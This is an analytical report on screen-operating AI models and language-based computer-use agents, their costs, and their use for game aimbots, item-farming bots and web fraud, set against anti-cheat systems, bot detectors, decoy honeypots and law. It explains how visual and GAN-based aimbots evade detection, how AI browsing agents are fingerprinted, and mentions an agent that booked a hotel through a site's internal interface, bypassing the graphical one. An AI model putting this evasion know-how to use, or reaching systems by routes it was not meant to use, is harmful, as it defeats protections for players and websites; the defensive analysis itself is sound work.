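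Yue and colleagues inferred labels for roughly ten times as much public video as they had recorded, trained a 600-million-parameter model on it, and then trained that model on the human recordings. It predicted players' actions better than the same model without the extra video, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play. The researchers suspect that footage from unrelated games had introduced odd movements. Their result shows that better prediction on recordings need not produce a better player. It does not contradict Standard Intelligence's result, which came from different tasks and a vastly larger collection of video.

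### Causal confusion

A model can also predict well for the wrong reason. In an example Yue and colleagues take from De Haan and colleagues, a model learns to drive from recordings in which a brake light is visible. Drivers usually brake for several moments, so when the light is on, the next action is probably to keep braking. The model can get a low loss by learning "brake when the light is on". On the road this rule is useless, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanies an action instead of on what causes it.

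Yue and colleagues built a toy version with two meaningful signals, an obstacle ahead and a light showing that the car braked a moment earlier, plus three signals of random noise. They trained small networks on perfect driving and measured

c = log p( brake | obstacle, light off ) − log p( brake | no obstacle, light on )

The value of c is high for a model that has learned the true cause and negative for one that follows the light. Networks with more layers reached a nearly correct rule sooner. The simplest possible network, which only adds weighted signals, made no progress even though a correct rule of that form exists.

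In a game, the player's last action can mislead a model in the same way as the brake light. Someone holding the forward key will almost certainly still be holding it a twentieth of a second later, so predicting that the player will repeat the last action is right on most frames. But a model that followed this rule would never turn a corner, and in an office program it might keep scrolling past the button it was supposed to press.

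To test how much their full-sized models relied on this shortcut, the researchers replaced about half the images in a sequence with images from other scenes in the same game. They left the record of past actions unchanged and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If a model only copied its past actions, its probabilities would hardly change. The change grew with model size and the amount of data, except when the researchers used only about 30 million frames, or some 400 hours of play.

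This is good evidence that larger models respond more to what is on the screen, but weaker evidence that they interpret it correctly, because a model could react strongly to the wrong part of an image, such as a score display. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced causal confusion when they had little data, so a fraudster who trained a model from scratch on a few hours of form-filling would probably end up with one that repeats itself. Starting from a model that has already learned to use the screen might avoid this, though their experiments did not test it.

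### Why copied behaviour has human timing

Removing past actions from the model's input would eliminate this shortcut. Yue and colleagues kept them because a version without them pressed and moved continuously, which looked wrong on screen. People often hold one direction for several seconds or stop briefly to look around, and the model learned these habits only when its input included its recent actions.

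A behaviour-cloning model picks up human-like delays as a side effect of learning to play. The loss covers every step of a recording, including those where the player did nothing, so it penalises a model that acts too early or too often. Suppose players wait between a fifth of a second and a full second before firing at a new target. The model gets the lowest loss by giving each delay a probability that matches how often players waited that long. When it then draws actions from those probabilities, its delays vary much as theirs did. The writer of a conventional bot has to add such variation deliberately.

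Open-P2P controls the mouse in a similar way. It first chooses a bin, or range of movements, and then draws an exact value within it from a bell-shaped curve fitted to the players' real movements. The researchers did this to make control smoother and improve play, and they do not mention avoiding detection in their paper.

The evaluators' counts cannot show whether bot-detection software would classify the model as human. The evaluators watched video, while behavioural bot detection can use the exact time and position of every input event. Open-P2P acts at 20 steps a second and FDM-1 at 30, which is much coarser than the timing of a person's hand movements. Open-P2P's memory also covers only ten seconds, so it has no basis for reproducing habits that develop over an hour, such as slowing down from fatigue.

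### Comparison with language-based agents

Language-based agents also control the keyboard and mouse, but more slowly, because they reason in words about each screenshot. OpenAI announced an early agent of this kind in *Computer-Using Agent* and said that the written reasoning helps the model track intermediate steps and adapt to unexpected events. The agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people scored 72.4%.

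That test has since become too easy for agents. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes its successor, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. It gives both the share of tasks that an agent finishes completely and a partial score for the checkpoints it reaches.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) put the best completion rate at 20.6% in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September the model had a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, against 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model. The July and September figures measure different things, so comparing them greatly exaggerates the progress made in those two months. The comparison with OpenAI's previous model is fair, and time per task also fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40 between those two models.

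OpenAI used another test, Agents' Last Exam, for the models that followed in November. It covers multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at about 59%, although Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced it.

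Standard Intelligence tested FDM-1 on its own suite, and Yue and colleagues tested their system on games, so neither system has a score comparable to these. The comparison must therefore be based on how the systems work.

An agent that finishes in 40 minutes what takes a skilled person an hour and a half can still react far too slowly to hit a moving target. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites independent measurements in which Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answer on a set of general tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster, which would still leave a wait of more than a minute and a half. Smaller models and lower effort settings respond much sooner, but no agent that writes out its reasoning before each click comes close to the speed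 of Open-P2P, which has to choose an action every twentieth of a second.

Steelman Labs argues that this weakness pushes language-based agents to avoid the graphical interface altogether. One agent, asked to book a hotel suite, found the website's internal programming interface and sent the reservation through it. On WebGames, a set of small tasks that need ordinary reactions and hand control, people succeeded more than 95% of the time and models did far worse. Steelman Labs has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a competing approach. Part of its case is also out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on the screen in professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor. Agents now find the right button much more reliably, but they still cannot watch the screen continuously while they think.

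Language-based agents have a large advantage in planning. A person can give one a goal in a sentence, and it can work out steps it has never seen anyone perform. OpenAI reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Open-P2P follows only simple instructions like those in its training data. FDM-1 has a far longer memory, which long tasks require, but remembering the earlier steps is not enough to work out the later ones.

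Open-P2P could not read most forms even if trained on them, because it shrinks the screen too much. When a screen 1,080 pixels high is reduced to 192, a letter 12 pixels high shrinks to about two, which is too few to recognise it. FDM-1's encoder can read text, although the typing and verbal results suggest that reading is a relative weakness. Language-based agents read text well and can interpret it, for example by recognising that a question about "previous losses" on an insurance form concerns earlier claims.

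A fraudster with unfamiliar forms to complete would therefore do better with a language-based agent today, while someone who wanted a bot for a fast game would do better with a model like Open-P2P. The two can also work together. Steelman Labs is building a system in which one model plans and a second, faster one controls the mouse and keyboard. Such a system could follow complicated instructions without a machine-like pause before every click.

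### What training and running these models cost

The published figures allow a rough estimate of costs. The sums below are simple arithmetic and do not come from the developers.

elefant-ai's *Open Pixel2Play (P2P)*, the code page for the model, puts the training time of the largest version at about 140 hours on eight H100s, and that of the smallest at about 70. The largest therefore took 1,120 H100-hours. At $4 an hour this comes to $4,480, or about $4,700 at the slightly higher price implied by Choi and colleagues' figures for their labelling model. The smallest would cost half as much. Even $4 may be too high. In Photoroom's *PRX Pixel*, an image-generation company reports spending roughly $1,500 to run 32 H200s, a newer chip, for 24 hours. That is about $2 per chip-hour, and at that price the largest model would cost around $2,200.

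These amounts cover one successful training run. They leave out failed experiments, the researchers' salaries and, above all, the recordings. At the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid Minecraft players, 8,300 hours of recordings would have cost $166,000. Anyone repeating the work would not have to pay that, because the recordings are public.

Running a model is cheaper still. One H100 can control 42 of Standard Intelligence's virtual desktops, so at $4 an hour for the H100, each desktop costs just under $0.10 an hour, or $0.05 at the lower price. These figures exclude network traffic, the cost of developing FDM-1, and the virtual machines themselves, each of which needs a processor core and eight gigabytes of memory. Open-P2P needs no data centre, but elefant-ai tested it with two high-end graphics cards, one for the model and one for the game. The Open-P2P page gives 50 milliseconds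 as the longest acceptable delay between image and action.

Users of language-based agents pay for every token. A Steelman Labs chart shows mid-2026 agents writing up to 240,000 tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens, so that much output would cost $9.60, before any charge for the screenshots. With GPT-6.2 Sol, it would cost $2.40. Running FDM-1 for 1.6 hours, the time a skilled person needs for a task, could cost about $0.15.

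Nobody has shown that FDM-1 can complete work of that length and difficulty, so a low hourly cost may not mean a low cost per finished task. If a model that costs $0.10 an hour succeeded in one of a hundred hour-long attempts, each success would cost $10, about as much as the expensive agent's output. A game bot can fail many times because the next match starts a minute later, but an insurer would probably notice 99 abandoned or garbled claims from the same source on its website before the hundredth went through.

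## Cheating and automated play in online games

A cheating program can help someone play an online game or play it for them. In a shooter, an aimbot moves the weapon onto an opponent while the player decides where to go and when to fight. It has to be fast and precise for a fraction of a second at a time, and it mostly harms people in the same match. In an online role-playing game, a farming bot can play unattended all night, collecting items or currency that its owner sells for real money. It has to run cheaply and reliably for hours, and it harms everyone who uses the game's economy.

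A model trained on screen video could be used to aim at opponents or to automate repetitive play, but Open-P2P, for example, is better suited to repetitive play. It receives low-resolution images in which a distant opponent is only a pixel or two wide, and so is hard to aim at. Walking a familiar route and attacking nearby monsters requires much less detail.

### Why a program that sees only the picture leaves fewer traces

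Most aimbots read the positions of other players from the game's memory. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (Shaikh, Ni and Dacier, 2026) explains that such a program has to attach itself to the running game. Commercial anti-cheat software runs at kernel level, the most privileged part of the operating system, and checks for programs that do this. It also scans for code shared by known cheats, much as antivirus software scans for known viruses.

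A visual aimbot works from the image on the screen, without reading or changing the game's memory. An object detector, a model that locates certain kinds of things in a picture, finds the opponents, and a simple rule moves the mouse towards them. Ordinary recording and streaming software also captures the screen, so screen capture alone is weak evidence of cheating. The aimbot can also run on a second computer, out of reach of any anti-cheat software on the computer running the game.

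Visual aimbots also avoid some suspicious behaviour. A player whose cheat reads memory may follow an opponent through a wall or fire before anyone appears, and many detectors look for this. A visual aimbot uses only what is on the player's screen, which makes it a weaker cheat but also lets it evade one of the better defences against memory-reading. Call of Duty, the shooter series published by Activision, now withholds information about hidden opponents from each player's machine, but this does not affect a program that never used that information.

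The game receives the model's mouse movements and key presses, so detection depends largely on whether they look human. Behaviour cloning tends to make them look human.

### The GAN-Aimbots experiment

In 2022, before general game-playing models of this kind were available, three researchers tested how well learned mouse movement could hide a cheat. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022), in *GAN-Aimbots*, built an aimbot from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator proposes mouse movements towards a target. The discriminator gives each movement a score D, which should be high for generated movements and low for human ones. Training makes each of these losses as small as possible:

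L_discriminator = D(human movement) − D(generated movement)

L_generator = D(generated movement) + distance between the final aim and the target

The generator therefore has to reach the target with movements that look human. It trained on 20 minutes of human play. During a game it received the last 20 mouse steps and the position of the nearest enemy, planned the next five steps, made the first one and planned again.

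Participants played the 1993 shooter Doom against six computer-controlled opponents. The researchers compared the GAN with two rule-based aimbots, "light" and "strong", which moved the aim a fixed share of the remaining distance to the target each frame and added a small random error. None of the aimbots fired the weapon.

They also built an automatic detector modelled on VACNet, a system used by the game company Valve. It examined three quarters of a second of mouse movement around each shot. The table gives the error rate at the point where the detector misses cheating as often as it flags honest play, so 50% would be no better than chance. In this test, the detector had been trained on examples from the same aimbot.

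| | Shots that hit | Kills per game | Detector's error rate | "Definitely cheating", experienced judges | "Definitely cheating", shooter players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aimbot | 31% | 12.1 | – | 4% | 0% |
| Light | 42% | 15.7 | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| Strong | 56% | 22.0 | 13% | 51% | 100% |
| GAN | 43% | 15.5 | 28% | 11% | 7% |

The GAN aimbot helped players about as much as the light aimbot and was harder to detect. When the detector had trained only on the rule-based aimbots, its error rate on two versions of the GAN rose to 42% and 38%. Kanervisto and colleagues also scored the detector on the assumption that one player in a hundred cheats, using a scale on which 1 is no better than flagging nobody. Its scores against the GAN were between 0.93 and 1.00. With so many honest players, even a moderate error rate produces far more false accusations than correct ones.

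For the last two columns, three experienced judges and three regular shooter players watched 60 clips of 30 seconds each. The judges found nothing suspicious in 71% of the GAN clips and 84% of the honest ones, while the players found nothing suspicious in 62% and 89%. The movement data help explain why the GAN often escaped suspicion. When people play, the correlation between one vertical mouse step and the next is 0.66. It was 0.65 for the GAN and 0.04 for the rule-based aimbots. The GAN also sometimes overshot its target, as people do.

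The researchers conclude that their aimbot remains undetectable, but one of their tests weakens this conclusion. When they averaged the detector's scores over many shots, the rule-based aimbots became easy to identify within ten shots, or about seven seconds of play. The GAN-based aimbot took more than 70 shots, or about a minute, after which the error rate approached zero but did not reliably reach it. This test assumes that the game company has a copy of the cheat to train the detector on. If it does, a half-hour match gives the detector much more than a minute of play to score.

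Kanervisto and colleagues published their code and data, and rated the possible harm of doing so on five points, three of which they rated low. They rated the magnitude of harm low because a cheat spoils people's time in a game without injuring or oppressing anyone, and because cheating was already common. They rated ease of access low because a cheater would have to collect new data, with no guarantee that the method would work in another game. They also gave a low rating to the chance that people with the necessary machine learning and programming skills would misuse the work. The published code ran only in the research version of Doom.

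The other two ratings were high. A capable person could use the findings immediately, and the method was simple enough that a private group might already have used it in secret. The researchers expected a net benefit because game companies would learn about the threat.

The low ratings for access and skill are harder to defend now. Yue and colleagues have published thousands of hours of recorded play and a working model. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* cites language models that help write software as one reason people with minimal expertise can build visual aimbots.

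### Vision-based cheats today

Visual aimbots were on sale before most of this research. *fake aim*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one that ran on a second computer and could fire automatically. The vendor withdrew it after hearing from Activision.

Game companies treat such cheats as a current problem. In *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats*, Kicevski (2026) reports that permanent bans from the basketball game began in November, with a new batch every 48 hours. Repeat offenders can also lose access from their console. Call of Duty's developers have warned that AI-based cheats running outside the game are getting harder for traditional anti-cheat systems to find, according to *В Call of Duty предупреждают* on the Russian site PlayGround.ru.

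The bans in NBA 2K27 suggest that Shaikh and colleagues go too far in calling visual aimbots "completely undetectable" by commercial kernel-level systems. Companies can combine those systems with other evidence, such as patterns in a player's inputs. But Kicevski does not say how many bans the company issued or how it detected the cheats, so readers cannot tell what share of these cheats it finds.

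The report also does not name the programs involved. The aimbots in the two 2026 studies use object detectors with separate aiming code, whereas Open-P2P and NitroGen (Magne et al.) learned whole sequences of play from recordings. The aimbots' success is therefore only indirect evidence of how those models could help a cheater.

Total ban figures are large but equally hard to interpret. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* report counts more than 263,000 cheaters banned from the series in a year that was not yet over, but it does not separate visual cheats from the rest. Wccftech's *Activision Says It Is Catching “97% of Cheaters”* reports that Activision claimed to catch "97% of cheaters" within 30 minutes of their first sign-in during the test release of Black Ops 7. A company can calculate that percentage only for cheaters it knows about, so undetected cheats do not affect the figure.

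Estimates of the money involved are even rougher. Planners and software companies at an industry summit in Shenzhen put China's black market in video games at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled Cheating Ecosystems* (2026). Vision-based cheats account for only part of that figure.

### Farming items and currency for sale

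*Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025), a paper from the South Korean game company NCSOFT, describes large farms of automated characters in online role-playing games. Their operators run optimised scripts and care more about efficiency and profit than about winning. The bots take resources that honest players would otherwise collect, and selling those resources for real money disrupts the game's economy.

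These scripts would be hard for a screen-video model to beat on cost. A script that repeats a route and a few key presses needs very little computing power, while a learned model has to process many images a second for every character. Even at the estimated $0.05 to $0.10 an hour for one of Standard Intelligence's virtual desktops, running a thousand characters around the clock would cost $1,200 to $2,400 a day, not including the virtual machines. The operator would have to earn that back from items that scripts can also collect.

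A model makes more sense where scripts fail. A script can get stuck when a game update moves a menu or changes a route, while a model that responds to the image might keep working or need only a few new recordings. The model could also vary its movements enough to avoid checks for exact repetition. Neither advantage is certain, because most published tests of these models last minutes and a farm has to run for days.

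Because operators run many characters, game companies can also look for groups of accounts that move through the game in similar ways. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2025) presents BotTRep, a system that does this without examples already marked as bots, which is useful because new farming routes appear every day. The tests mainly used data from Lineage W, an NCSOFT game.

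Teleportation makes this harder, because two places far apart on the map may be one step apart in play. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2026) describes a successor to BotTRep that handles this by measuring closeness in two ways. It learns one measure from the order in which characters visit zones, so zones linked by a teleport count as close. The other is the ordinary distance between map coordinates. The system matches BotTRep's quality and trains three to five times faster without a graphics chip, which makes regular retraining practical. A major publisher has used it in live games since late 2024.

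Human-like mouse movement would probably do little to hide a farm from such a system. Fifty characters might each click slightly differently but still visit the same profitable places at the same hours, because they serve the same owner. The owner could spread them out, but some would then have to work in less profitable places.

### What the defences catch, and what their mistakes cost

**Software and hardware checks.** Call of Duty's kernel-level driver looks for unauthorised programs that interact with the game and runs only while the game is open. Newer checks look for external devices that read the computer's memory. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that the game also uses a Microsoft service for ranked matches to confirm remotely that a PC's security settings are intact.

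These measures are well suited to cheats that tamper with the game or the operating system, but a model that works from the screen image can run on a PC that passes every check. Hardware bans are still useful once a company has caught someone, because replacing a computer costs more than opening a new account. Honest players have to accept highly privileged software, and those whose computers do not meet the requirements cannot play ranked matches.

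The same update introduced detection based on the timing, consistency and response patterns of a player's inputs. It targets devices such as the Cronus Zen, which sit between the controller and the game and correct the player's aim. The system checks for precision that is physically impossible with a standard controller or mouse. A model that imitates ordinary players would not need that level of precision, so this kind of check would be a weak defence against it.

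Such checks could also flag disabled players whose equipment produces unusual inputs. Activision says the devices banned in Call of Duty "masquerade as accessibility devices" and points to the game's own accessibility options and supported hardware, but it gives no error rate.

**Statistics on the game server.** A cheater cannot tamper with records kept on the game company's servers. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects cheaters from recordings of matches in the shooter Counter-Strike 2. For every kill, it calculates how fast the player's aim moved, how it accelerated and how sharply it turned over 96 of the game's smallest time steps. It then combines the results for all the kills into one verdict for the match. The data came from a commercial gaming platform and covered 5,486 players, 350 of them cheaters.

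The researchers report up to 90.7% recall and a false positive rate of 4.1%. Both figures come from averages weighted by the size of each group, and honest players far outnumber cheaters. As a result, the reported recall is identical to overall accuracy rather than the share of cheaters caught, and the reported false positive rate is one minus average precision rather than the share of honest players flagged.

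The published averages for the default test imply that the detector caught about 96 of the 127 cheaters and wrongly flagged about 178 of the 1,754 honest players. About one in ten honest players was therefore flagged, and about two thirds of all flagged players were honest. The detector could still help staff choose which matches to review, especially since it marks the suspicious moments, but automatic bans based on its flags would be indefensible.

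Two research groups have tried to expose visual aimbots with decoys. Shaikh and colleagues display small patches on the screen that an object detector mistakes for opponents but people see as meaningless patterns. If a player keeps shooting at them, the server has evidence of an aimbot. When the researchers knew which detector the cheat used, most patch sizes achieved detection rates above 90%. Larger patches achieved 60–90% against other detectors from the same family. The server gets no such evidence if the aimbot only moves the mouse and the player does the firing, so the researchers suggest flooding that player's screen with patches until the cheat becomes useless.

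*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* describes a system that detects aimbots using misleading patterns built into the game world. Decoy textures on walls attracted the aimbot in 96.9% of simulated views, and camouflage on the characters hid them from it in 85.1%. Twenty participants then each played one match without an aimbot and one with an aimbot, on a Counter-Strike 2 map with 16 decoys. The system classified all 40 matches correctly. Zhang and colleagues' detector, tested on the same matches, found only three of the 20 cheaters.

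The reported false positive rate for honest players, about 3.5 in 100 million, is calculated, not observed. One of 306 honest encounters with a decoy looked like cheating, and the reported rate is the cube of 1/306, which is the chance that three particular encounters all go wrong. But honest players had about 15 encounters per match, and any three could go wrong, which raises the rate to about one in 65,000 matches on the same assumptions. A game with a million matches a day would then accuse about 15 honest players daily. Even that assumes that errors are independent, whereas a player with an unusual habit might trigger several. The observed data alone, 20 honest matches without an error, are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

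Decoys may also fail against models trained on screen video. They exploit the way an object detector recognises a human shape, and a model that learned to play from recordings may respond to different features. Their small size is another obstacle, since Open-P2P would shrink Shaikh and colleagues' largest patch from 30 pixels across to about three pixels by five. Neither group tested a model of this kind.

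*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) uses server records from League of Legends to look for accounts that more than one person plays, including cases of boosting, where a stronger player raises someone else's rank. It builds a behavioural fingerprint of how each account is usually played. Comparing new play with this fingerprint could also expose an owner who hands an account to a model, because the model would bring habits learned from other people. The comparison would not help with a new account that a model has played from the start. It might also wrongly flag a sibling who borrows the account, or a player who returns after an injury, as cheating.

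A game company can also make farming less profitable by capping trades, delaying them for new accounts or tying valuable items to the character that earned them. These rules work even when a bot plays like a human, because they restrict selling rather than gameplay. They don't stop aimbots, and they get in the way of honest players who want to trade or give items to friends.

### Wrongful bans

Human review reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. Son and Kim argue that game companies need human oversight of bot detection to prevent false positives and reduce legal risk. Call of Duty's security chief, David Andrews, has explained how the company reviews automated bans (GamerHeadlines, *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews*, 2026).

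A well-known streamer who had reported a cheater in the new shooter WARDOGS was permanently banned himself. The game combines AI detection with human review, and a human moderator had confused the two players, according to the Japanese report *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026). The developer, Bulkhead, quickly reversed the ban, and its chief executive apologised. The streamer's fame may have contributed to the quick response.

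Cheaters can also use a detection system against honest players. In 2024 Activision admitted that people had exploited a flaw in its anti-cheat system to get legitimate players banned. It said the problem had affected a small number of accounts, all of which it had restored (The Verge, 2024). A cheat seller claimed the number was much larger. The seller had an obvious interest in embarrassing Activision, which had its own interest in playing the problem down.

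The risk of wrongful bans will probably grow if cheats become more human-like, because a company that wants to catch them has to accept weaker evidence and will then ban more honest players. Collecting evidence over several matches is safer, but it lets the cheater spoil those matches.

### The law on selling cheats and bots

The leading American case on game bots concerns Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft while its owner was away. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard, the game's publisher, but did not infringe its copyright, because the contract's rule against bots had too little to do with copying.

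The court still found Glider's seller, MDY, liable under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids selling tools for getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Blizzard's Warden software scanned for bots and blocked players who ran them, and MDY had designed Glider to evade it. The court sent a further claim, that MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players, back for trial.

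Activision relied on the same act when it sued the German company EngineOwning in 2022. JURIST's *Activision sues German company for selling Call of Duty cheating software* (2022) reports Activision's allegation that EngineOwning had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from its cheats. In 2024 a federal court in California awarded Activision about $14.5 million in a default judgment, so the court did not have to decide between competing arguments at a trial.

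The act applies less clearly to a program that only watches the screen. Its seller could argue that the program bypasses no technical measure, since it never touches the game's memory or the scanner. That argument would be weak if the seller had advertised the program as a way to avoid detection, and stronger for a general model published for research. The claim of interference with contracts does not depend on how the program works, so it may be more useful against sellers of screen-video bots.

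Most enforcement against cheat sellers ends before a court judgment. Activision says it has pursued 375 cheat resellers and sent 80 formal demands to stop, and that 30 sellers have closed (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters*). One of its targets charged up to £79.99 a quarter for Call of Duty cheats. Legal pressure works best on businesses like this, which have customers, income and an address, and has much less effect on someone who adapts a freely available model at home and sells nothing.

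## Fraud and fake activity on websites

Fraudulent accounts and purchases only have to get past a website's checks, and scripts and low-paid workers already manage this on a large scale. A model that controls a keyboard and mouse could take over some of the work, mainly filling in unfamiliar forms and passing tests meant to block bots. How much this would help fraudsters depends on how far those steps currently limit them.

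### Four schemes and what limits them

To create accounts in bulk, a fraudster needs phone numbers and IP addresses, which show a site where a connection comes from. For each account, the fraudster has to fill in a sign-up form, solve any puzzle and enter the code that the site sends by text message. A script can do most of this on a site it was written for, but it fails when the form changes. A screen-operating model might cope with the change, but the fraudster would still need a phone number for each account.

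Phone numbers for verifying fake accounts are cheap in most countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) tracked the daily price of text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 US cents for a Facebook account, 10 for Instagram and 12 for Amazon. Prices are high in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

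Clicking costs even less. If a sign-up takes three minutes on one of Standard Intelligence's virtual desktops, at the earlier estimate of $0.05 to $0.10 an hour, the model's share of the cost is between a quarter and half a cent. A ten-cent phone number costs 20 to 40 times as much. A better model would save the fraudster some programming, but it could hardly make the accounts cheaper.

The low prices depend on large suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that in October 2025 European police shut down a service that rented out phone numbers registered to people from over 80 countries. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* says that police seized about 1,200 devices running 40,000 SIM cards, and that customers had used the service to create more than 49 million accounts. Closing such a supplier affects every fraudster who bought from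 it, whatever software they use to fill in sign-up forms.

A fraudster can profit from false advertising clicks by setting up a website that carries adverts and having programs click on them. A screen-operating model could click an advert and then browse the advertiser's site like an interested customer. It could not supply the many network addresses needed to make the clicks appear to come from different visitors, or an account with an advertising company that pays the fraudster.

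Scripts already generate fake views, likes and comments more cheaply than a model probably could. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, citing a 2022–23 study from a NATO research centre, reports that €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate a view cost about a hundredth of a cent, and running a virtual desktop for 30 seconds would cost several times as much. Fraudsters would profit from switching to a model only where filters reject crude clicks and each accepted click earns much more than a view does.

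Bulk buyers of tickets, games consoles or shoes try to check out before other customers and resell what they get. Scripts are fast enough for this on a familiar site. A model might do better than a script when the seller changes the queue page or the seat map, but the buyer still needs enough accounts and payment cards to get around purchase limits.

Attempts to take over an account usually start with a stolen password. Scripts can test long lists of passwords without looking at a screen. A model would be more useful after the login, when the thief has to find the right menu on an unfamiliar bank or shop website and change where the money goes. Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, stops many thieves before that point. Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* says this protection can dramatically reduce unauthorised access, with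 some inconvenience for real users.

### The BOTS Act and the Elite Events case

Bulk buyers can get around purchase limits by spreading their purchases across many accounts. In 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, accused the ticket broker Elite Events of evading purchase limits for more than 2,400 events. For one Metallica concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, it allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets, an average of fewer than four per account, so no single account had to exceed the limit.

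The complaint describes hundreds of accounts in the names of employees or invented people, thousands of virtual card numbers, and proxy services that hid the buyers' network addresses. Elite Events also employed hundreds of "agents", many of them abroad, who were apparently people hired to do the buying. A screen-operating model could have done their work, but the company would still have needed the accounts, cards and proxy services.

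The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that enforces ticket limits or rules on the order of purchase. It applies to any person who does this, whether they use a script, a hired worker or a learned model. The Act covers only tickets, so it does not apply to other goods such as game consoles or shoes.

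Elite Events and its owners agreed to settle, so no court tested the allegations. The proposed order sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million but suspends most of it once they pay $300,000, because they cannot afford the rest. It also bans them from using multiple accounts or network addresses to get around limits.

The act has probably deterred few brokers, because the FTC has rarely enforced it. When the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, over hundreds of thousands of tickets, the National Consumers League counted the suit as only the second enforcement in nearly a decade. According to the FTC, the owners of Elite Events had even boasted about their circumvention software in a television documentary. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026) reports that an FTC official named the act as a priority in March, so enforcement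 may now become more regular.

### What behavioural bot detection measures

Websites also look at how a visitor uses the page. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for researchers who run online studies, recommends recording the time between key presses, how long each key stays down, and how often people use backspace. It also lists mouse speed and pauses, where the cursor hovers, and how often someone switches to another window. Some systems also track scrolling and the order in which a visitor opens pages.

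A script on the page records keyboard and mouse events, and software computes numbers from them, such as the average time a key stays down and how much that time varies. A classifier then learns from sessions already known to come from a person or a program. One common type consists of many small decision trees. A tree might check whether the cursor moved between clicks, then whether the keys were down for unusually short times, and use the results to add to the score for "person" or "program". The site decides how high the "program" score has to be before it blocks the visitor or asks for further proof.

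In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested this approach on seven AI browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Each agent did 1,000 runs on a purpose-built website, where it booked flights, shopped or wrote in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

The agents were easy to distinguish from the students. Their cursors jumped straight to the place they clicked, while the students' cursors moved across the screen to get there. Some agents pasted text or filled boxes without pressing any keys. Those that typed left less than ten milliseconds between keys on average, and their timing varied much less than the students' did. The students often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

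A classifier that used only behaviour reached an F1 of 0.999 at identifying the students and each of the seven agents. On a task missing from its training data, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details, such as fonts and screen size, raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so they do not measure how often the classifier mistook agents for people.

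Wang and colleagues also turned on the free AI-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The tools stopped only one agent, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six finished their tasks. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, show that a detector's categories affect how well it catches AI agents. They trained four classifiers to separate people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth flagged them all as bots. When the researchers added "AI agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent session.

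The agents remained detectable in 524 further sessions in which their cursors replayed the paths of real people. They used Playwright, a common browser automation tool, which does not produce the full stream of small pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse does. The detector could use this difference and ignore the shape of the path. The researchers did not test agents that send input through the operating system.

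The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who only used a mouse, while Claude also typed and scrolled, so the detector might have learned to recognise the task rather than the agent. The researchers repeated the test without the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and detection stayed at 100%. This makes the result more convincing, although the people and the agents still used different pages.

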